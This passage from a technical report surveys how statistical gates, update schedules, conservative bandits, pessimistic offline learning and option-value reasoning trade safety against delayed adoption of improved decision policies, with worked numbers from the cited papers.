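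The proof requires levels with a finite sum, tests that rarely pass a worthless candidate at any point in the series, and one value of C that covers every test. An organisation can keep adopting improvements by giving later tests more data. If gains of 0.05 keep coming and each is tested on the number of cases in the third column, each has at least an 80% chance of passing, and adoptions never stop. Sharing evidence between tests may also work if a statistical argument justifies it. No such value of C exists if some result can occur only when the improvement is real, because observing that result once is enough to prove the improvement.

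Starting a new budget every year also restores the power, but the guarantee then covers only one year at a time. With ten annual budgets of 0.05, the risk over the decade can be as high as 50%.

Limiting the share of wrong adoptions does not by itself remove the problem. The charges in Gao and colleagues' scheme also add up to no more than the budget, q, and the same reasoning limits the expected number of adoptions to e^(Cq), a limit that is usually far larger but still finite. They prove that their gate eventually accepts nearly every improving candidate, but only for a fixed number of rounds as the data per test grow without limit. The proof also requires a tolerated loss above zero.

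### Updating on a schedule

An organisation could decide in advance when to update instead of testing each candidate. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) considers an organisation that retrains its policy as data arrive. New versions are better than old ones on average, though any particular version may be worse. Before any of them exist, the organisation picks the dates when it will switch to the newest version. It aims to maximise total value while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a budget. The paper writes this budget as ε, but this report uses B because ε already stands for the tolerated loss.

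How long should it wait between updates? Suppose the value of the latest version rises by μ per period on average, with random variation of size σ. The ratio μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio of improvement. After h periods, the newest version is ahead of the one in use by μh on average, while the random part of the difference has grown only to σ√h. The chance that the newest version is actually worse therefore falls roughly as e^(−μ²h/2σ²). Over T periods there are T/h updates, and their risks together must not exceed B. Each update can thus carry a risk of about B/T, ignoring smaller factors, and solving for h gives

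h ≈ 2 ln(T/B) / (μ/σ)²

Halving the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples the wait, as it does for a single test. The safety budget B affects the wait only through the logarithm ln(T/B). With T = 1,000, cutting B from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, so a tenfold reduction in harmful updates makes the wait 25% longer. As the horizon grows, the fraction of it spent waiting approaches zero and the number of updates increases without limit.

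The 25% comes from the leading term alone, which is accurate only for very long horizons. Solving the risk condition numerically for evenly spaced updates gives larger increases. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the wait rises by nearly half, from about 30 periods to 44. With a ratio of 0.1, it rises from about 335 to 625. The extra safety still lengthens the wait by much less than a factor of ten, but by more than 25%, especially when improvement is noisy.

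Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by computing schedules from records of past learning runs. For every pair of dates, they estimated the value of keeping a version from the first date to the second, and the chance that updating on the second date would be harmful. An algorithm then found the sequence of dates with the highest total value within the budget. In their simulations, which used low, medium and high signal-to-noise ratios, a learner assigned one of two treatments and produced 60 successive versions.

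At B = 0.01, in the high-signal simulation, the computed schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, while the best schedule with equal intervals captured 53%. The learner improved fastest early on, and the computed schedule placed most of its updates in the first half of the run. A schedule that could vary its intervals but had to divide the risk equally among updates came within six percentage points of the best at every budget.

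The other settings were much less favourable. The smallest budget that allowed any update was 0.03 in the medium-signal simulation and 0.203 in the low-signal one, so both kept their first policy throughout at B = 0.01.

The same happened with real clinical data. Zhou and colleagues used 19,285 patient records from the International Stroke Trial to train rules for deciding who should get aspirin, with the aim that patients be alive and independent after six months. They resampled the records to create 500 artificial learning histories, each with 46 versions of the rule trained on between 4,000 and 15,250 records. The first update needed a budget of 0.432, meaning that even the safest available update had a 43% chance of doing harm. Updating at all 45 opportunities would have produced about 22.5 harmful updates, the number expected by chance. At that point, extra data were hardly improving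 the rule, so a strict budget that blocked every update gave up little benefit.

These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Zhou and colleagues chose the schedules and scored them on the same learning histories. Their budget also counts every harmful update equally, whether the loss is trivial or disastrous.

The larger difference from a gate is that the schedule never tests a candidate. On the set date, the organisation installs the newest version, even if it is bad. The schedule's safety depends on past learning runs being a good guide to future ones.

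This is also why the growing number of updates doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, under which adoptions stop. Their gate must reject worthless candidates at any point in the series, even if the source of candidates has gone bad, and each test must do this with a limited amount of fresh data. A schedule would always adopt a worthless candidate, so it fails the theorem's condition on tests. It keeps errors rare by waiting until worthless candidates should be rare, which works only if improvement continues as before. An organisation can keep updating if it trusts its learning process. Otherwise, it must collect more evidence for each test or accept that updates will stop.

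### A ceiling for agents that are already good

A gate can also stop adoptions because little room for improvement remains. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own setup, or harness, while the language model stays the same. Such agents usually learn from tasks they failed, so a change may fix those failures but break something that used to work.

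Their basic rule separately estimates how much the candidate gains on tasks the agent had failed and how much its scores change, up or down, on tasks the agent had solved. This change must stay within a limit, d. The rule then conservatively counts a loss of the full d on the solved tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the gain on failed tasks exceeds this loss plus an allowance for measurement error.

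Take an agent that solves 87% of its tasks, with d = 0.10 and a measurement allowance of 0.05. A perfect candidate would repair all the failures and gain 0.13. The rule assumes a loss of 0.87 × 0.10 = 0.087 on the solved tasks and adds the 0.05, for a total of 0.137. Since 0.13 is less than 0.137, the gate turns down even a perfect candidate. In general, Cai and colleagues show that, as long as measurement errors stay within their allowance, the rule can validate an improvement only while the agent's average score is below

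1 − (1 − Z) × d − e

where Z is the agent's failure rate and e is the measurement allowance. For tasks that are simply solved or failed, with these settings, the ceiling is a success rate of about 86.4%. Perfect measurement would raise it only to 90.9%.

The alternative rule of Cai and colleagues measures how much the candidate loses on the solved tasks and subtracts that loss, with its margin of error, instead of the full d. A candidate that breaks none of those tasks is no longer penalized for damage it might have done. In the example, the perfect candidate passes if the remaining error in measuring its gain is below about 0.08. With matching settings and the same data, the new rule accepts everything the old one accepts and has the same error guarantee. Rejecting improvements above the old ceiling therefore added no safety.

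Measurement error still limits both rules. If the agent is u short of a perfect score, no candidate can gain more than u, so the gate must detect smaller differences as the agent improves. Cai and colleagues describe a test design for the new rule in which the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly as 1/u². Halving u therefore multiplies the total number of runs by about sixteen.

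They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any valid rule needs grows at least as fast as 1/u. For a failure rate of 20% and a gap of one percentage point, this minimum is only two runs. The number actually needed near the top could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two results.

### Paying for trials out of past results

The gates described so far give an unproven candidate no cases outside a test. Another approach lets it handle some real cases, as long as total results never fall too far behind the incumbent's. In bandit problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the result of the one it chose. Its regret is the benefit it loses compared with always taking the best action, much like the benefit lost to a gate. In 2016, Yifan Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced conservative bandits, a version with this kind of safety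 rule.

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) restate the rule that the total expected score must always be at least a fraction 1 − c of what the incumbent alone would have scored. With c = 0.1, the algorithm may trail the incumbent by up to 10%. A standard learning algorithm suggests an action, and the safety rule allows it only if the total would still meet this minimum on a cautious estimate of the action's score. Otherwise the incumbent handles the case.

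Each case the incumbent handles adds to the surplus that makes trials possible. If the incumbent scores r per case, the line rises by (1 − c) × r, which leaves a surplus of c × r. The most cautious estimate assumes that a trial scores nothing and so uses up (1 − c) × r of the surplus. On that assumption, the incumbent must handle nine cases for each trial when c = 0.1, and 99 when c = 0.01.

This wait adds a term to the regret. Suppose 1,000 trials are enough to recognise an action that is better than the incumbent by 0.1 per case. At c = 0.1, the incumbent may first have to handle 9,000 cases, which loses 900 units of benefit. At c = 0.01, the wait may grow to 99,000 cases and the loss to 9,900 units. In practice the wait is shorter, because the cautious estimate rises as good results come in.

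The added loss is roughly proportional to 1/c, but the organisation incurs it only once. After that, it uses the better action, which adds more to the surplus than the incumbent did. With ten times as many cases, the added loss would be about the same, so over a long horizon it becomes a small part of the total.

The calculation gets harder when a decision affects later cases. Garcelon and colleagues point out that returning to the incumbent may not rebuild the surplus straight away if a trial has left things in a worse state. For example, if a new stock-ordering policy empties the warehouse, the old policy has to start again with no stock. They also explain that the rule has to use expected scores because even the best policy can have bad luck, so no algorithm can guarantee that its actual results will always meet the rule. Their algorithm meets the expected-score rule at every moment with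 high probability and still learns.

The total shortfall allowed by a 10% tolerance grows with the number of cases, though. For an incumbent that scores 0.5 per case, it reaches 5,000 units after 100,000 cases. Some organisations would want the total shortfall to stay below a fixed amount forever. Lattimore showed in 2015 that if the incumbent always takes the same action, an algorithm that guarantees this must, in the worst case, have regret that grows in proportion to the number of cases. The algorithm can hardly ever try another action, so it may never detect that one has become better. Under-deployment then continues at the same rate for as long as the organisation operates.

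Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, avoid this result by assuming that the incumbent chooses at random and gives every action at least a fixed probability p. The incumbent's own cases then provide information about all the alternatives. Their algorithm, which builds on earlier work by Müller and colleagues, keeps the shortfall against the incumbent nearly constant, while its regret against the best single action over T cases grows only as √(T/p), apart from logarithmic factors. It works even if the scores change in the worst possible way.

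The algorithm takes larger risks only after it has made gains that can cover them. Let M be the most that an ordinary learning algorithm could lose over the whole period. At first, this learner gets a weight of 1/M in each decision and the incumbent gets the rest, so the expected shortfall is at most about one unit. Once the incumbent trails the best alternative by more than about 2M in the data, the mixture must already be at least one unit ahead of the incumbent. The algorithm then doubles the learner's weight and begins a new phase, which risks two units but gains at least two if it is completed. After three completed phases, the algorithm is at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units ahead. The fourth phase risks 8, so the total shortfall is still at most about one unit, and the same bound holds for any number of phases.

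Late results complicate this, because the incumbent may look better or worse than it is while outcomes are still missing. Hu and colleagues raise the threshold for each new phase to allow for the missing results. Because the total delay isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with a low guess. Whenever the delays exceed that guess, the algorithm sets a new one at twice the observed total and restarts cautiously. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall then grows with the logarithm of the total delay, and the regret gains a term proportional to the square root of that delay. In simulations with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, the shortfall stayed bounded with no delays, with moderate delays, and with occasional very long ones.

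When results arrive at once, the claim in the paper's subtitle that safety adds no regret holds if the incumbent chooses among all its actions equally often. Regret then grows at the same rate as without any safety requirement, apart from logarithmic factors. For other incumbents, no algorithm can avoid extra regret. With 100 actions, √(T/p) is about 3.2 times what it would be for an incumbent that chose evenly if p = 0.001, as in the simulations, and ten times if p = 0.0001.

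The randomness has its own downside, which the guarantee doesn't count because it compares the algorithm with the randomised incumbent. If an incumbent gives each of 99 other actions a probability of 0.001, it departs from its preferred action in 9.9% of cases. If the other actions are much worse, as they may be in a hospital, the harm in those cases could outweigh the benefit of the improvements they help to find.

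## Theory: when waiting for proof is the right rule

A gate that delays good candidates can still be the best rule if it prevents enough harm to make up for the delay. The natural comparison is with a rule of adopting, without proof, any candidate whose expected gain is positive, meaning that its possible gains outweigh its possible losses when each is weighted by its probability.

In the simplest case, switching costs nothing and the organisation has no reason beforehand to favour either policy. Under the expected-gain rule, it then picks whichever policy scored higher in the test, however small the margin. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes half the time, so the rule works like a gate with an error level of 50%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) traces this advice to Herbert Simon, who gave it in 1945 for choices that have to be made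 at a given time.

An organisation that prefers a 5% level must think wrong adoptions much worse than missed improvements, and Tetenov reports how much worse. Suppose any wrong adoption loses K points and any missed improvement loses one. A gate has probability α of adopting a candidate almost identical to the incumbent, so the expected loss is about Kα if the candidate is slightly worse and 1 − α if it is slightly better. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, at α = 1/(K + 1). A 5% level therefore implies K = 19, and a 1% level implies K = 99.

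This scoring penalizes a trivial mistake as heavily as a disaster. If the penalty grows with the size of the mistake, a 5% level implies that a unit of harm counts 102 times as much as a unit of missed benefit, and a 1% level implies 970 times. Someone who minds losses three times as much as gains would choose 34%. The ratios are so high because the bad candidates most likely to pass are only slightly worse than the incumbent, so they do little harm. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, make the related objection that the 5% convention stays the same however serious each kind of error is.

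### The error level that the stakes imply

An organisation that knows something about its candidates can work out a level of its own. Suppose a share p of them are good and raise the score by μ on each of H future cases. The rest leave the score unchanged, but adopting one does harm C, through the cost of changing over or through side effects that the score omits. Averaged over all candidates, the gate is worth

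p × μH × power − (1 − p) × C × α

Loosening the gate raises both the power and α. This pays as long as the extra good adoptions bring in more than the extra bad ones cost. At the best level, a small rise in α raises the power by exactly λ times as much, where

λ = [(1 − p)/p] × [C/(μH)]

The first bracket holds the odds against a candidate being good, and the second holds the ratio of harm from a bad adoption to benefit from a good one. For a test based on the normal distribution, let s be the gain μ divided by the standard error of the test's estimate. The organisation should then adopt a candidate that scores at least z standard errors above the incumbent, with

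z = s/2 + (ln λ)/s

and the best α is the area under the bell curve beyond z. At that threshold the expected benefit of adopting equals the expected harm, so this is the expected-gain rule again, written as a gate.

The normal test of 2,470 cases mentioned earlier has 80% power at α = 0.05 to detect a gain of 0.05, which makes s about 2.5. The table applies this test to three invented situations. The last two columns give the average net benefit per candidate tested, in points of score.

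| Situation | Good candidates | Benefit of a good adoption | Harm of a bad one | Best error level | Net benefit at that level | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup of a customer-service agent, 100,000 future cases | 1 in 4 | 5,000 | 500 | 22% | 1,110 | 980 |
| The same, 10,000 future cases | 1 in 4 | 500 | 500 | 4.6% | 81 | 81 |
| Hospital dosing rule, 100,000 future cases | 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.4% | 145 | −500 |

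A 5% gate is too strict for the busy customer-service agent. Wrongly adopting a policy wastes some engineering time, while adopting a good one brings benefits for years, so the gate gives up about an eighth of the achievable benefit. If the agent had a tenth as many future cases, 5% would be almost exactly right. For the hospital, 5% is far too lax. Good rules are rare there, and a bad one does four times as much harm as a good one does good, so a 5% gate would leave patients worse off than rejecting every candidate would.

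The number of future cases, H, matters in the first two rows because the harm occurs only once. If the harm builds up case by case, as in the hospital, H multiplies both the harm and the benefit and cancels out, so it affects only how long a test is worth running. The best level also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many test cases, the level for the first row drops from 22% to below 0.01%, since a test that large can avoid nearly all errors of both kinds. A fixed 5% is then too lax even for the less harmful mistake.

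### Choosing the size of a trial by regret

Often nobody can estimate p credibly. Manski and Tetenov choose a trial size without it in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (2015), published the following year as *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016). For any pair of true success rates, they define a rule's regret as the gap between the two rates multiplied by the probability that the rule picks the worse treatment. They then find the smallest trial that keeps regret below a chosen limit for every possible pair of rates.

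Their calculations cover treatments that either succeed or fail, tested on two groups of equal size. To keep regret within one percentage point, a doctor who simply picks the treatment with more successes needs 145 patients per group. A doctor who adopts the new treatment only when it passes a 5% significance test needs 3,488, or 24 times as many. With a 1% test, the doctor needs 7,963 per group.

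A conventional trial with 80% power to detect a ten-point improvement takes 309 patients per group, and following its significance test leaves a regret of up to 3.4 points. Picking the better-scoring treatment after only 17 patients per group leaves at most 3. The larger trial does worse because its test often misses improvements smaller than ten points. When the real gain is five points, the test misses it about two times in three, which loses 3.3 points on average.

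Few doctors would be happy with 17 patients, though, because the rule would choose the worse of two treatments 13 points apart nearly a quarter of the time. Side effects are a bigger problem, because one that appears in none of 17 patients could still affect one in six. Manski and Tetenov also count a wrong adoption and a missed improvement of the same size as equally bad, and anyone who disagrees needs a larger trial. They also extend their analysis to patients excluded from the trial. If a tenth of future patients belong to an excluded group, and nothing is known about how that group responds, their bound on regret never falls below ten points, however large the trial.

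A stricter error level would not help much with harms the score doesn't measure. With enough data, a gain of 0.001 passes at any error level, even if the candidate does ten times as much unmeasured harm. An organisation that suspects an average unmeasured harm of 0.01 per case should require an expected gain above 0.01, or measure more outcomes.

### Candidates that look better than they are

The case for strictness is stronger when an organisation selects its candidates by their results. Suppose it tests 40 candidates that are only as good as the incumbent and picks the one with the highest score. On average, that candidate will appear about 2.2 standard errors better than the incumbent, enough to pass a 5% test on the same data. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

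A fresh test removes that bias, but even a fresh result can mislead if good candidates are rare. Suppose the true advantages of a company's candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so that only about one in 44 is an improvement. (Companies can estimate such a curve from their archives of past tests.) One candidate shows a gain of 0.05 in a fresh test with a standard error of 0.02, which is 2.5 standard errors above zero and enough to pass even a 1% gate. To find the expected gain, the company averages the test result with the −0.02, weighting each by one over its variance, and gets −0.006. It would therefore adopt the candidate under the gate but reject it under the expected-gain rule. If the curve were centred on zero, the expected gain would be 0.01, and any positive result would be enough to justify adoption.

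Algorithms that learn from fixed records face this problem on a much larger scale, because they choose among enormous numbers of policies. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, imagine 1,000 possible actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 recorded trials. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has one recorded trial. At least one of those 999 will almost certainly have succeeded by luck, which gives it a perfect record. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest average therefore nearly always picks a terrible one, whereas an algorithm that picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound nearly always picks the first.

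Buckman and colleagues prove a general version. When an algorithm picks the option with the highest estimate, its regret is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if at least one good option isn't undervalued by much. The second is the largest overestimate of any option. Underestimating most of the good options therefore does little harm as long as one of them is not underestimated by much, but a single large overestimate can lead the algorithm to a bad choice. A pessimistic algorithm underestimates more in order to overestimate less. Buckman and colleagues expect this tradeoff to be worthwhile in most real problems, where bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data provide little information about most of them.

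Buckman and colleagues' algorithms have a setting that runs from no pessimism to full pessimism. The worst-case bound keeps improving as pessimism increases, but they write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. In Freeway, one of four small video games in their experiments, the pessimistic algorithm barely improved on copying the old policy, while an algorithm with no pessimism came close to the best possible score on moderately varied data.

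Some pessimistic algorithms penalise a policy for departing from the one that collected the data, no matter how much data there is, so they may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. A penalty based on actual uncertainty shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argue that worst-case reasoning does not favour pessimism. In their setting, an algorithm must choose an option after seeing a fixed number of past results for each. It picks the option with the highest average result plus *a*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of results for that option. The algorithm is pessimistic if *a* is negative, neutral if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. They prove that for a wide range of *a*, all three kinds have worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best that any algorithm can achieve.

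The three algorithms perform very differently on individual problems. The pessimistic algorithm does well if the records contain plenty of data on at least one good option. The optimistic one does well if the records thoroughly cover the bad options and neglect the good ones, because it then chooses a neglected option. Xiao and colleagues show that no algorithm comes close to the best on every problem, since any algorithm that is excellent in some situation must do arbitrarily worse than a rival in another.

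A gate with a single candidate is a choice between an option with a long record and one with a short record. Xiao and colleagues simulated this case with the true difference ranging evenly from strongly favouring one option to strongly favouring the other. Pessimism and optimism each did better half the time. So with one candidate, no prior knowledge and symmetrical stakes, there is no mathematical reason to favour the incumbent. As the number of options grew, the share of problems in which pessimism did better approached 100%.

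Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion by which pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two algorithms can be arbitrarily bad. It compares an algorithm's regret with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the same records. But the criterion allows more regret when the best option has rarely been tried, which is when a gate is most likely to miss an improvement.

Whether pessimism helps therefore depends largely on the current rule. A hospital whose rule came through good trials has plenty of data on a good option, and pessimism favors keeping it. But pessimism favors the current rule just as strongly when that rule is poor and never had to pass a gate.

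### Gates that discourage weak proposals

Theoregoing analysis assumed that the gate does not affect which candidates are submitted, but an easy gate may attract worse ones. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that does not. The company pays for a trial and profits if the regulator approves the product. A worthless product passes with probability α. If the trial costs 10 million and approval is worth 100 million, a company with a worthless product can expect to receive 15 million when α is 15%, so the trial is worth running. When α is 5%, it can expect only 5 million, so it does not run the trial.

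The gate thus deters every worthless proposal as long as

α < cost of the trial / profit from approval

Repeated attempts don't get around this, because the company pays for each trial before seeing its result and loses money on average each time. Going much below the ratio gains nothing, because the worthless proposals are already gone and a stricter test only rejects more good ones. In Tetenov's 2017 slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, the ratio is 14.9% for an average late-stage drug trial and 2.7% for a drug in the top tenth by sales.

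This gives a better reason for a strict level than the harm ratio of 102 did, at least where bad ideas are easy to invent. Tetenov shows that a regulator with some idea of the mix of proposals should still set a looser gate than full deterrence requires. A few slightly harmful products then get through, but every good one has a better chance of approval. As the share of bad ideas approaches 100%, the best gate tightens towards full deterrence. But a regulator with a gate already in place never sees the proposals it has deterred, and so can't observe how bad the mix would be without it.

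Later work uses the same reasoning. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) reaches the same ceiling on α and adds that a company's decision to pay for a trial is evidence of what the company believes. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), Chen, Hossain and Chen look for the threshold that best balances wrong approvals and wrong rejections once companies adjust to it.

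The mechanism works only if the proposer pays for the test. When a company tests its own employees' ideas at its own expense, an employee with a weak idea loses little by submitting it, and no practical error level will deter weak submissions. Strict gates can also discourage good proposals. An opinion article from FEE, a US free-market foundation, argues that a cautious drug regulator lowers the reward for research and so reduces the number of new drugs that reach testing. In Tetenov's model, the proposer of a product that works will not test it if its chance of passing is too low to justify the cost of the trial.

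### The value of being able to wait

Irreversible harm is another reason to wait, even when the expected gain is positive. Suppose a candidate policy is equally likely to gain 10 units a year or lose 6, over ten years, and that adoption is permanent. Adopting it now is worth 2 units a year on average, or 20 in all. If a one-year trial would reveal which kind it is, an organisation that waits gives up the first year but adopts only a good candidate, which is worth half of 90, or 45. Being able to decide later, with better information, therefore adds 25 units, which economists call option value.

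Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974 for construction projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They argued that a company should make an irreversible investment only if its expected value exceeds its cost by enough to make up for losing the option to wait. Neither argument assumes that the decision-maker is risk-averse.

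If the organisation can reverse the change after a year and learns from using it, adopting now becomes the better choice. The organisation gains 2 units on average in the first year and then keeps the candidate only if it is good, for a total of 47, compared with 45 if it waits for the trial.

The option is also worth nothing if the wait produces no information. After an idle year, the organisation faces the same gamble with nine years left, worth 18 instead of 20, and each further year reduces the value by another 2. But a small chance of learning something can justify a wait. In this example, waiting one year is worthwhile if the probability of a decisive result is above about 7%. A hospital that only collects more records of its incumbent policy may have a lower chance than that.

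Sometimes only deployment can supply the information. The FEE article points out that testing of a drug continues after approval, so doctors can discover and correct a wrong approval. This favours early adoption when the harm is visible and the change is reversible. If the harm is permanent, a limited trial can recover most of the option value. In the example, an organisation could adopt the candidate at one of ten sites. Even if that site had to keep a bad policy for all ten years, the plan would be worth 42.5 units, compared with 20 for adopting everywhere at once.

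These calculations require someone to list the possible harms in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised learning agent for situations where nobody can. The agent holds many hypotheses about how its actions affect the world, each with a probability. It considers the most probable ones, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds its pessimism setting, β. If the top three have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 12%, an agent with β = 0.80 considers the first two and an agent with β = 0.95 considers all three. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses.

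The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

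A high β also keeps the agent from causing events that have never happened before. For any such event within a broad class, one of the agent's hypotheses is that the event would end all reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never drops that hypothesis, so it avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The bound on the probability that the agent causes the event is proportional to 1 − β, so raising β from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the bound tenfold. But the constant of proportionality may be very large, so β may have to be extremely close to 1 before the bound is useful.

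The agent doesn't need to know which unprecedented events are bad, so the guarantee also applies to harmless and beneficial ones. An improvement that involves something new may have to wait until the mentor tries it.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at every setting of β. For complicated environments, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent would outperform a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They prove only what happens eventually and give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, because no algorithm can guarantee a limit on regret in a world where a single mistake can do permanent damage.

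## Experiments with learned decision policies

The theory so far gives the loss for an assumed gain. Simulations can also show which of a gate's rejections were mistakes. Few of the experiments below report how many improvements the gate missed, but most report enough to show roughly how much loss it caused.

### One candidate and one test

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015 uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for a candidate policy that is predicted to pass, and keeps the rest for a single test. If no policy is predicted to pass, the algorithm tests the one with the highest predicted lower bound. The incumbent stays in use if the candidate fails.

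Splitting the data leaves less for the test, but a test on unused data avoids the bias from picking the best of many policies.

Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds at a 5% error level, all computed from importance-weighted records. The first was the exact capped bound described earlier. The second, Student's t-test, treats the average result as normally distributed, which is inaccurate when a few results are very large. The third, the bootstrap, redraws the recorded results 2,000 times and uses the spread of the resulting averages.

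One task was to drive a simulated car up a hill. With the exact bound and 50 recorded runs, the algorithm never changed the policy in 100 trials. With 900 runs it did, and a more careful search for candidate policies reduced that number to 400. A second version of the algorithm repeats the search as new runs arrive. In that version, the bootstrap produced improvements after as few as 50 runs, and the t-test fell between the bootstrap and the exact bound. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the exact guarantee seems to have delayed the first policy change by a factor of eight or more. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

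The approximate bounds save time by giving up the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues also checked the bounds on samples from a known distribution with a long upper tail. The exact bound was as overly conservative as in the tests described earlier, but the bootstrap bound exceeded the true mean about 5% of the time at every sample size from 20 to 2,000, almost exactly the permitted rate. But on other distributions, the t-test and bootstrap bounds can both exceed the true mean more often than permitted.

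Harmful adoptions were rare with every bound. They stayed below 0.6% for the car, and there were none in a small grid world or in an advertising simulation built from a large company's data, though the advertising results came from only ten trials. These results probably make the approximate bounds look safer than they are. In the grid world, for instance, the incumbent was chosen to leave room for improvement, and even a lax gate makes few mistakes when most candidates are much better than the incumbent.

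After 200 runs with the t-test or the bootstrap, policies from a single search scored about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from the repeated version scored between 0.7 and 0.86. The repeated version had adopted an improvement early, and the improved policy then produced records of better decisions, which made even better policies easier to certify. A gate that delays the first adoption therefore also delays the later ones that build on it, an effect that the calculation for a single change leaves out. But the repeated version reused old test data, so even with the exact bound, its guarantee strictly covers only the first change.

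### Changing only what the records cover

A gate that accepts or rejects a whole policy can lose a clear improvement in common situations because the policy is doubtful in rare ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) presents an algorithm that treats each action in each situation separately, based on how often it appears in the records. If the count reaches a threshold, the algorithm may change how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Otherwise the new policy takes it as often as the incumbent does.

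In an invented example, one kind of patient appears 1,000 times in the records. The incumbent gave treatment A to 700 of them, B to 200, C to 80 and D to 20. The true success rates are 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%, so the incumbent succeeds 52.6% of the time. Suppose the estimates from the records happen to be exactly right.

| Count threshold | Treatments the algorithm may change | New policy | Success rate | Loss compared with always giving D |
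|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D | D always | 70.0% | 0 |
| 50 | A, B, C | C 98%, D 2% | 65.1% | 4.9 points |
| 100 | A, B | B 90%, C 8%, D 2% | 56.1% | 13.9 points |
| 500 | A | Same as the incumbent | 52.6% | 17.4 points |

The threshold sets how cautious the algorithm is, much as the error level does for an ordinary gate. Any threshold above 200 restores the incumbent completely, because A is then the only treatment the algorithm may change, and its patients cannot be moved to another. A low threshold is risky because a success rate estimated from 20 outcomes has a standard error of about 10 points, twice D's true lead over C, so the algorithm could easily pick the wrong one. Quadrupling the threshold halves that error but also rules out treatments the incumbent rarely used, however good they are.

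In randomly generated simulated problems, Laroche and colleagues found that their method beat existing algorithms on both average performance and safety. A variant that may use a poorly recorded action less often than the incumbent policy, but never more often, did better still. That makes sense, since dropping a rare action that looks bad is less risky than adopting a rare one that looks good.

Baseline bootstrapping requires knowing how often the incumbent takes each action in each situation, but doctors can't supply a formula for their own behaviour. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. In a given situation, their method recommends an action only if the records contain it often enough and its estimated value is at least as high as the incumbent's. They call a situation with such an action a decision point. In all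 other situations, the method returns "defer" and the incumbent decides. A clinician can review the resulting short list of changes before anyone uses it.

With a threshold of 100, this method would give everyone in the example treatment B, for a success rate of 55.0%. That is slightly lower than with baseline bootstrapping, which keeps the incumbent's occasional use of C and D. But the method can also change decisions when only one treatment is common. If a doctor's usual choice works better than the rare exceptions, the method recommends the usual choice every time.

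Sharma and colleagues also built a problem in which a more pessimistic algorithm misses an obvious improvement. The best first action leads to one of many good states. The records contain plenty of evidence that the action works, but each of those states appears only a few times. The pessimistic algorithm penalises uncertainty about each state, so it did badly even with fairly large datasets, as measured by the average of the worst 5% of results. The decision-point method uses the results that followed the action in the records, whichever state came next, so it doesn't need much data on each state.

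In a second problem, eight of the ten actions were terrible, one was the best, and one was the mediocre one the incumbent chose most often. Sharma and colleagues explain that conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded behaviour, has no good setting here, because a strong penalty keeps it on the mediocre action and a weak one lets it try the terrible ones. Baseline bootstrapping didn't reliably find a safe policy either. In a grid world, the decision-point method matched its rivals on average and, as measured by its worst results, still improved safely on the incumbent. A count threshold can therefore lose less benefit than a general penalty on anything unusual, but only if the records contain enough examples of a better action.

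### More adoptions at the same error level

Comparing gates at the same error level helps separate the loss caused by the safety requirement from the loss caused by weak statistics. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *CSPI-MT* for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, such as patients with a high risk score.

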